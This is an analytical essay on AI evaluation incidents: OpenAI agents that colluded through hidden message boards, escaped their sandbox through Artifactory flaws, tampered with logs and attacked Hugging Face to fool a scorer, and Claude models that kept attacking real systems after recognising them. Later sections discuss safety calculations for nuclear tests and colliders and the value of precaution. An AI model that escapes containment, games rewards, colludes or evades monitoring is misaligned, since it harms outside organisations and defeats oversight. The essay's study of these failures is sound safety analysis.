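These tests gave less evidence of what many agents could do together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They judged that together the agents had reached several milestones that a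 single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time to work.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, lists five things she got badly wrong when the investigation began: the number of agents, the extent of their messaging, their goal, their willingness to risk their own tasks for the group, and their attempts to tamper with their logs. She made these mistakes even though she had already read OpenAI's first announcement and knew that an attack had occurred and which company it had hit.

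OpenAI also had reason to expect the agents to try something like this. The technical report classes their behaviour as reward hacking and links to OpenAI's post on CoastRunners from a decade earlier. The company also had more recent evidence from another internal model, built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how that model failed in new ways that the company's evaluations had missed, which led OpenAI to pause access to it. IT Brief reports that in one test the model was told to share its results only on Slack, but it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. OpenAI published this account on July 20, but the episode was older. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace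 During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that the company had kept the model offline for months.

Training had strengthened the inclination. In one task, an agent had to give a post on a mock social network a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward. After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed old transcripts with improved methods and found that such probing had become more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model that led the intrusion. The evidence therefore existed before July, but staff would have had to look for it.

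Impossible tasks made matters worse. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its 898 tasks might have no solution, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 percent. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

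(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

Leaving out the 198 tasks would probably have kept many agents from searching for a way to cheat, without anyone having to predict what they would try. But it might also have removed tasks that were merely very hard, which a test of maximum ability needs. The danger also arose outside OpenAI. Epoch AI mentions a case in which AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, and the model tried to get into the evaluation infrastructure.

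Models also show this inclination in ordinary testing. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, AISI reported in July that all five frontier models it examined tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, in 8 to 14 percent of runs. In about half of its cheating runs, Sol attacked a system other than the target. The report may have appeared too late to help OpenAI, but a developer could have run a similar test on its own models.

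### The route, and what the repairs achieved

Nobody at OpenAI could reasonably have predicted the intrusion's exact route. It combined previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, credentials that third parties had left exposed on the internet, and further flaws at Hugging Face.

Even the reason for attacking Hugging Face would have been hard to guess. The agents broke in mainly to learn more about the scorer, in the hope of fooling it, though most people, including Cotra, first assumed they wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not rely on this method because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never implemented that check,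 so submitting the flags would have worked.

A designer who searched the scoring for loopholes might well have found the weakness in the flags. She would then have expected the agents to exploit it and do nothing more. To predict the attack on Hugging Face, she would have had to foresee that the agents would misunderstand how OpenAI scored them. OpenAI's own report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online, so the two accounts differ on the motive even with the transcripts available.

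The kind of route was much easier to foresee. Agents had tried to get out through Artifactory on May 8, succeeded by May 26 and taken the service over on June 26. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, makes the more general point that an environment connected to a service for downloading packages is not truly sealed off. By July 7 it was reasonable to forecast that agents would find another flaw in Artifactory, and a team could have acted on that forecast without knowing which flaw.

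In May, agents on unrelated training tasks had already searched Hugging Face for a missing file and used credentials exposed online to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion, and nothing in its report suggests that staff noticed it at the time.

The repairs of July 5 and 6 stopped three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory, and some attempts to regain administrator rights on July 9. But agents reached the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and OpenAI had suspended the cyber evaluations for part of that time. Agents also made a new message board by writing messages into folder names, where the old one had consisted of files. On July 13 they regained administrator rights through another previously unknown flaw.

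The repairs also didn't change the agents' inclination to work around obstacles. OpenAI had trained its research model while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed, and training had sometimes rewarded the model for such workarounds. The unsolved tasks were still in the test. The result resembles two of Lyu and colleagues' patched training runs, in which another trick soon replaced the leading one after they blocked it.

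An OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Booth that the company always tries to patch such escapes but that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". That is a good argument against relying on patches, but not against containment in general. Starting on July 20, OpenAI cut its research environment off from Artifactory, and it later removed the service from the environment altogether. This closes every route through Artifactory, including those nobody has found, but makes it harder for agents to install the software they need.

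### Why detection took so long

OpenAI had less excuse for the slow detection, which resulted from how it had set up its monitoring. The anonymous employee told Booth that OpenAI closely watches agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system it does not monitor by default. The technical report states that the company had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on coding rather than research work. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that an attack lasting several days might go unseen. By contrast, Hugging Face found the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort through its security data, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

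A little over three days passed between the agents' first contact with the internet on July 8 and the first leak of data from Hugging Face, so there was time to act. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but has not been independently tested, because the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation. It is also easier to build a monitor that catches a known incident than one that catches a future one.

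On June 27 the tool worked and the responders understood much of what they saw, but the run continued, so more alerts alone would not have been enough. OpenAI has therefore also changed its rule for serious alerts. Staff should now pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Under that rule, the June 27 alert should have led to a pause if the company had classed it as serious.

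### How the warnings looked at the time

OpenAI's verdict on itself is cautious. With hindsight, the report concedes, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

The company has a good defense. ExploitGym tells models to attack software, so a responder could read network scanning as overeager work on the task. A research team saw the May activity, while security staff handled the June alert. OpenAI adds that when the leaders responsible for incident response made the repairs in July, they still did not know of the message board or grasp the importance of the agents' communication. Nobody at the time saw the events in one sequence, as a reader of the report does. That sequence also includes only the signals that turned out to matter, and knowing the outcome makes such signals look more telling, as it did for Fischhoff's students reading about the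 Gurkhas. The report gives no count of similar alerts that came to nothing. If there were hundreds, the one on June 27 may have looked routine.

Critics reply that the warnings were too many and too similar for OpenAI to be excused. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count several missed chances from late May onwards. Mowshowitz, writing before the technical report came out, argued in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that OpenAI knew its models regularly escaped from sandboxes and "just didn't look". The technical report shows he was partly wrong, because staff did look on June 27 and July 5. The first group of responders had already identified the message board, but leaders still did not know about it a week later. The more specific criticism is that the company had the information but did not get it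 to the people who decided whether to carry on.

The two decisions to carry on deserve different judgments. The report gives no sign that the on-call staff on June 27 knew the agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before. Their advice looks poor now, but it is hard to say how it would have looked to someone who had only the alert and the first findings. By July 7, OpenAI knew that an attacker inside its own research environment had compromised the service through a previously unknown flaw. It had fixed that flaw but had little reason to think there were no others. Restarting the evaluations with the same service attached was therefore a gamble, even judged without knowledge of the Hugging Face intrusion.

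The investigation by METR and Redwood does not settle who was right. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which excluded the events of May, and the agreement also excluded the company's response. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. Their strongest evidence is about what the agents were inclined to do. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

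### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

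The consequences varied and would have been hard to guess. In four runs, the invented company Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

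All three incidents depended on the environment being able to connect to public addresses, which somebody could have checked by trying to connect to one from inside. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating the access paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incidents dated back to April. Once the company looked, it found all three within two days. The two affected organisations it had been able to contact had not noticed the incidents.

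Occasional spot checks of transcripts would probably have missed the problem. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including at least one of the six. Testing the connection would have revealed the problem even if no model had used the connection yet.

Anthropic contrasts its incidents favourably with OpenAI's, calling its own closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. That is fair for how Claude got out, since it used an open path while OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws. It is less convincing for what happened next, because Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognising that the system was real. Leaving an open path unchecked is also a worse oversight than missing an unknown flaw.

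In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Mowshowitz faults both companies for not first having their models try as hard as they could to break out. At Anthropic, even a brief attempt would have exposed the open connection. At OpenAI, a brief attempt by a few agents might have found nothing, since the message board existed only because many agents were running at once. Agents were also more likely to join it when their tasks were harder and they had longer to work. An informative test there would have had to be nearly as large as the evaluation, with the agents cut off from any real network.

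## Calculations before nuclear tests and collider runs

Some runs cannot be tested safely beforehand. An evaluator can disconnect a sandbox from the network and let agents attack it, but physicists who feared that a nuclear explosion might burn the whole atmosphere had to decide by calculation. So did the teams behind a hydrogen bomb test in 1954 and a particle collider in 1999.

### Igniting the atmosphere

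As early as 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might be hot enough to make light atomic nuclei in air or water fuse, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). Fusion releases energy, so the fusing air might heat the air around it until that fused too, and the reaction could spread around the Earth. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, who thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

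Teller gave the problem to his colleague Emil Konopinski. In a 1991 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Bethe and Teller reached the same conclusion in further calculations, and the first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

The best-known version of the argument is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, more than a year after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, and the wartime reasoning was probably similar. But LA-602 can't show exactly what the physicists knew when they went ahead with the test. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then relied on longer extrapolations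 from known facts.

For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air must produce energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered collisions between two nitrogen nuclei the most dangerous reaction. The energy gained per nucleus per second is

gain = ½ n⟨σv⟩Q,

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre and Q is the energy that one reaction releases. The cross section σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed, and the brackets denote an average over all collisions. The factor of ½ is there because each reaction uses two nuclei.

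Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that any two nuclei that touched would react and release 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts). The gain per nucleus is then about 0.42√T MeV per microsecond, where the temperature T is also in MeV. At 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, the gain is 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

Hot nuclei lose energy to electrons, which radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter and was only about 1.6 just above 10 MeV.

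No bomb then planned could have produced such temperatures in enough air. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, because the reaction products would escape from a smaller one with much of their energy. A sphere of that size contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and heating them to 10 MeV would take the energy released by fissioning more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a still larger fireball, escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and remove more of their energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that this effect made a chain reaction in air impossible even with enormous bombs.

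They were less confident in their closing paragraphs, where they allowed for a "distant probability" that some less simple mode of burning could sustain itself. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work highly desirable. Exaggerating σ and Q protects against errors in those two quantities, but not against a process missing from the balance. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, made a similar point in March 1946 about a planned underwater test. He thought that even the best minds lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen in such unfamiliar conditions.

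Later work supports the report's conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the water contains and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

LA-602 gives no probability of catastrophe, but Compton reportedly gave one. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) recounts an interview in which Compton said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, saw no way that a meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. He asked Bethe in 2000, and Bethe thought that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. The physicists had good evidence that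 ignition would not happen, but they seem to have had no agreed way to turn it into a probability or to decide what probability was too high.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, nine years after Trinity, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers at Los Alamos had calculated that it would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Radioactive fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, where people developed radiation sickness. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, and one of the crew died. The harm to these people was irreversible, though the test did not threaten the planet.

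The usual explanation concerns the fuel, a compound of deuterium and lithium. About 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and splits into helium and tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium fuses with deuterium, and this releases energy and more neutrons. The remaining 60 percent was lithium-7. The designers expected it to absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which takes nearly a second to decay, far too long to affect the explosion. But a neutron with more than about 2.5 MeV can split lithium-7 as well:

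neutron + lithium-7 → helium-4 + tritium + neutron.

This reaction produces tritium without using up the neutron. The extra tritium fuses, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

If this explanation is right, the designers could have found the error beforehand. They knew that fusion of deuterium and tritium produces neutrons of about 14 MeV, and they could have calculated from the masses of the nuclei that such a neutron can split the isotope that made up most of their lithium. Measuring the rate of this reaction required only a small sample of lithium and a source of fast neutrons. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, note that the production of tritium by fast neutrons on either isotope was already of interest in the 1940s and 1950s.

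However, Bates and Chadwick also dispute the usual explanation. Their modern calculations indicate that lithium-7 reactions did not contribute very significantly to Bravo's yield. They agree that the methods of the early 1950s treated these reactions crudely, but deny that this explains an underprediction by a factor of two. If they are right, measuring lithium-7 properly would have corrected a real error but left most of the underprediction. The case also shows another hazard of hindsight, which is that people who know a calculation failed may settle on a cause that sounds obvious and blame the designers for missing it, even though it made little difference.

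Planning for a yield well above the forecast would have helped, whatever the cause of the error. The wind had been turning east, toward the inhabited atolls, and the predicted fallout was only just within the acceptable range when the scientific director, Alvin Graves, decided to proceed. That left no room for an error in the yield. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the actual yield was almost twice the highest prediction.

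Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction, an error larger than LA-602's smallest safety factor of 1.6. LA-602 used exaggerated inputs, whereas the Bravo designers used their best estimates, so the comparison doesn't mean that the atmosphere was nearly ignited. A safety factor of 1.6 with pessimistic assumptions may be safer than a factor of 3 with realistic ones. But Bravo shows that experts at a leading laboratory could get such a calculation badly wrong even when they knew the problem was dangerous.

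### Strangelets and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek had discussed a possible disaster at the machine in a published letter. He called it "not plausible", but the letter prompted many media inquiries. Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a safety review, and they finished it by the end of September.

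*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examines three possibilities. The collider might create a black hole that swallows matter, push empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light, or produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many particles called strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

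Jaffe and colleagues argue that the strangelet disaster requires four conditions. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to matter, collisions must be able to produce such lumps, and their most stable form must have negative charge. They found each condition unlikely. If the four were independent and each had a 1 percent chance of being true, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100 million. But the arguments against them rest partly on the same theory of quarks, so one mistake in that theory could weaken several of them at once.

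The reviewers also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth, and RHIC was expected to add 2 × 10¹¹. If none of the natural ones changed the state of empty space, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most about

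2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

This resembles the rule of three for a search that finds no exploits, and it likewise depends on whether the past trials resemble the new ones. For strangelets, they resemble each other less. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older accelerator without destroying it. But RHIC uses gold, which is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and its energies are higher. Also, when a cosmic ray strikes a nucleus at rest, the products keep moving at high speed and may break up before they can do harm, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave slow products.

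Dar, De Rujula and Heinz therefore used collisions between cosmic rays in open space, where slow strangelets could form. Stars would later have swept these up and exploded, so the observed rate of such explosions limits how often strangelets can form. This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might decay before it reached a star but last long enough to do damage on Earth. Kent (2000) lists further gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, though none affects the theoretical case that dangerous strangelets are unlikely to exist or to form at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues regard the theoretical case as the main one, and point out that the assumptions needed to escape the cosmic-ray limits would not make a dangerous strangelet more likely.

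### How small is small enough?

Kent's 2003 paper mostly leaves the physics alone and asks what the numbers mean. Dar and his colleagues had found that the chance of a fast catastrophe during ten years of RHIC was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and presented this as reassuring. With six billion people on Earth, a risk at that limit amounts to

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 120 expected deaths.

The most cautious limit that Jaffe's group derived from the Moon's survival, 10⁻⁵, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Few laboratories would be permitted to run an experiment expected to kill even 120 people. These figures leave out future generations.

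Some of the original reassurances were mistaken. Dar and his colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit on the risk works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so it would not rule out near-certain destruction. The first version of the Brookhaven review described limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, its authors withdrew such claims and said they were not trying to decide what risk would be acceptable. Kent objects that, as he understands it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it in April 2003.

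Kent proposes a standard based on existing policy on radiation hazards. He argues that consistency with that policy would require a catastrophe risk of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even if one tolerates risk readily and gives no weight to future lives. A risk of that size means six expected deaths in a million years, and the limit is about two million times stricter than the one Dar and his colleagues had obtained.

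Kent stresses that these limits are upper bounds, not estimates. A limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means only that the evidence cannot exclude a risk of that size, and the real risk may be zero. The figure of 120 deaths therefore shows that the cosmic-ray evidence was too weak to justify the run on its own, not that RHIC was likely to kill anyone. The theoretical arguments might still have justified the decision, but Brookhaven would then have had to defend them to the public on their own merits. Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in it. The Brookhaven panel instead calculated the limits first and then judged them comfortable.

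### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety argument can also contain a mistake that its authors do not know about. Ord and colleagues call the catastrophe X and the statement that the argument is sound A. The argument is either sound or flawed (¬A), so the total probability of catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

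P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | ¬A)P(¬A).

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose it puts this at one in a billion, 10⁻⁹. Suppose too that the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and that if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The total is a thousand times the report's figure of 10⁻⁹, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). If 10⁻⁴⁰ replaced 10⁻⁹ and the other two numbers stayed the same, the total would still be about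 one in a million.

Retraction rates offer a rough check on the one-in-a-thousand estimate for a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that medical and biological journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals do. A paper can be seriously wrong without being retracted, so the true rate of flaws may be higher, though physics may be more reliable than medicine. The strangelet analysis by Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000.

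It helps to check separately for an inadequate theory, a model that leaves something out, and a mistake in the calculation. Ord and colleagues treat Castle Bravo as a failure of the model, since the designers knew the relevant physics but, on the usual account, left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century underestimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Checking the arithmetic in LA-602 would find a mistake like the orbiter's but not the less simple mode of burning that its authors worried about.

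In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if most planets like it had been destroyed, observers would exist only on the surviving ones. They corrected for this using the age of the Earth relative to other planets and calculated a risk below 10⁻¹² per year. The corrected argument was still reassuring, and RHIC had done no harm, but neither fact shows that the original review was good enough.

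### Guessing the last number

The obvious objection is that P(X | ¬A) is guesswork. The one in a thousand in the example does not come from data, and it is hard to see what data could provide it. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to choose for the LHC. The total depends heavily on the choice. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a reported risk of one in a billion, it varies as follows:

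| Guess for the risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| Zero | about 1 in a billion |

As the last row shows, anyone who uses the report's figure as it stands is also guessing, because they assume that a flaw would add no risk. That guess is the hardest to defend. Ord and colleagues do not need an exact value for the risk given a flaw, because they can ask what value would make the total risk acceptable and whether anybody has argued for it. For the LHC, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk must then stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. It may well be that low, but somebody has to give a reason to think so.

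*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies more generally that risk managers often have to derive imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments, and that when they must choose, they have nothing better to use. Doing nothing is also an option and has to be compared with the others using the same rough numbers.

Critics could answer that P(X | ¬A) is sometimes very small for good reasons. Most mistakes in a proof that strangelets are harmless would not make strangelets dangerous. If a step failed, physicists would still have no evidence that strange matter is stable or negatively charged. Jaffe and colleagues make this kind of argument in their remark about the cosmic-ray limits. Bethe went further in his reply to Kent, holding that the conditions for igniting the atmosphere could not plausibly be reached and that it made no sense to attach a probability to them. The formula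 can accommodate both views with a very small P(X | ¬A). The result then depends heavily on that value, although little of a typical safety report is about it.

Another worry is that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a catastrophe, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. This reply applies less well to a new machine, because someone has proposed a mechanism and the alternative is to leave the machine off, perhaps only until further checks are done.

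Even if a team can't settle the last number, it can reduce the chance of a flaw, which is multiplied by that number. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having devil's advocates argue for the danger while another group assesses it. They also recommend using independent arguments that would not fail together. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Mangano published an analysis of black holes at the LHC that has this structure. They argue first that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If that is wrong and the black holes are stable, they should keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that got stuck inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If stable black holes instead lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers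 can still see.

If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. The real probability is higher, because the same physicists wrote all three arguments and some of the physics is shared between them. But the last argument relies partly on the observation that old white dwarfs exist, which would hold even if the theory of how black holes evaporate were wrong.

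## How irreversibility changes the value of precaution

Having independent teams repeat a safety calculation takes time and money, and for most experiments it would be a waste. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against trying to prevent every harm in advance. He thought resilience, which means recovering from errors and learning from them, was usually a better strategy than anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them. He also asked whether adding more and more safety measures improves safety.

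### Trial and error, and its condition

Wildavsky's main reason was that people learn things from errors that they could not have worked out beforehand. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his ideas, quotes his remark that without errors "there is also less new learning". He also drew on ecology, where animal populations in mild, stable environments vary less in number but cope worse with chance extremes of climate. By analogy, a society that suppresses every small shock may lose the ability to handle a large one.

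The recorded cases of reward hacking support his view as long as errors do little harm. OpenAI's team discovered the lagoon loophole in CoastRunners by letting the boat run. Designers can often foresee the kind of loophole but not the particular one. A team that tries to close every loophole in advance will therefore spend much of its effort on gaps that no system would have used. Since almost every proxy ranks some policies wrongly, a team that had to remove all loopholes before its first run could never start.

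The argument works only if people survive their errors and can correct them. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that in a situation where the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

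People who agree on this principle can still disagree about which situation they are in. AEI (2024), a Washington think tank, used Wildavsky's work to criticise SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It objected that the bill seemed to assume a government committee could choose the proper safety measures. The objection is reasonable if developers can correct their mistakes as they go, but much weaker for any harm they can't correct, because then nobody gets the chance to learn which measures would have been proper.

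### A worked example

Suppose a run gains 100 points if its design is sound. There is a 10 percent chance that the design contains a serious loophole, in which case the run gains nothing and causes a loss of L. For 20 points, the team can buy a test that finds the loophole 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds it, the team cancels the run. The expected values are

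run untested: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × L

test first: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.2 × L − 20.

| Loss L | Run untested | Test first | Do not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | 69 | 0 |
| 500 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −410 | −30 | 0 |

If the loss is 50, the test lowers the expected value, so the team should run without it. The test raises the expected value once the loss exceeds 250. Above 3,500, even a tested run has a negative expected value.

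A precaution can be well worth taking and still not justify the run. When the loss is 5,000 points, testing improves the result by 380 points for a team that is determined to run. But a team that can cancel the run should do so, even if the test used no resources. A clean result lowers the chance of a loophole from 10 to about 2.2 percent, which still leaves an expected loss of about 109 points against an expected gain of 98.

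With a loss of 5,000, a better test could change the decision, because testing first has a positive value if the test finds the loophole more than 86 percent of the time. The team could also add a second test that has the same detection rate and subtracts the same number of points. If the two tests miss loopholes independently, 4 percent of loopholes would get past both, and the plan would be worth 30 points. If the second test misses exactly what the first one does, the plan is worth −50, because the second test subtracts points without finding any more loopholes.

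The example so far leaves out learning from the failure, which Wildavsky valued most. Suppose the team can repair a known loophole for free and then run again. With a loss of 50, running untested is now worth 95 points, because a failed first run leads to a successful second one. Testing first is worth 79. With an irreversible loss of 5,000, the team can't run again after a failure. It can still repair a loophole that the test finds, but this only raises the value of testing first from −30 to −22.

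A large loss also makes it more important to estimate the probability of a loophole correctly. If the loss is 50, running untested is the best choice for any probability below 50 percent, so an estimate of 10 percent could be nearly five times too low without changing the decision. If the loss is 5,000, testing and then running is worth −30 when the probability is 10 percent but +25 when it is 5 percent. Small errors that would be harmless in a simulation can therefore decide whether an irreversible run goes ahead. The test's detection rate is also an estimate, and the chance that it is wrong may matter more than the figure itself, as with the safety reports that Ord and colleagues analysed.

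### When waiting pays

A team may also be able to wait until it knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this choice for the development of wild land, and Claude Henry published similar work the same year. Building on a wild valley can't be undone. If people may later learn more about how much they value the valley, preserving it for now has an extra value, because they can still decide whether to build after they learn more. The OECD, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, calls this the quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Even people who care only about average outcomes should take it into account.

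Take the run with a loss of 500, and suppose there is no test to buy. In a year's time researchers will be able to tell for certain whether the loophole exists, and the delay costs 30 points. The team can compare three values:

- Running now is worth 90 − 50 = 40.
- Waiting, learning nothing and running anyway is worth 40 − 30 = 10.
- Waiting, learning the answer and running only if the design is sound is worth 90 − 30 = 60.

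The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two values, or 50 points. A team that forgot it would learn something by waiting would compare 40 with 10 and run at once, instead of comparing 40 with 60 and waiting.

Those 50 points, the quasi-option value, do not include the cost of the delay. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this value from the net value of waiting, a measure named after the economists Dixit and Pindyck. Here the net value is 60 − 40 = 20 points. If the delay cost 60 points instead of 30, the quasi-option value would still be 50, but the net value of waiting would fall to −10, so the team should run now.

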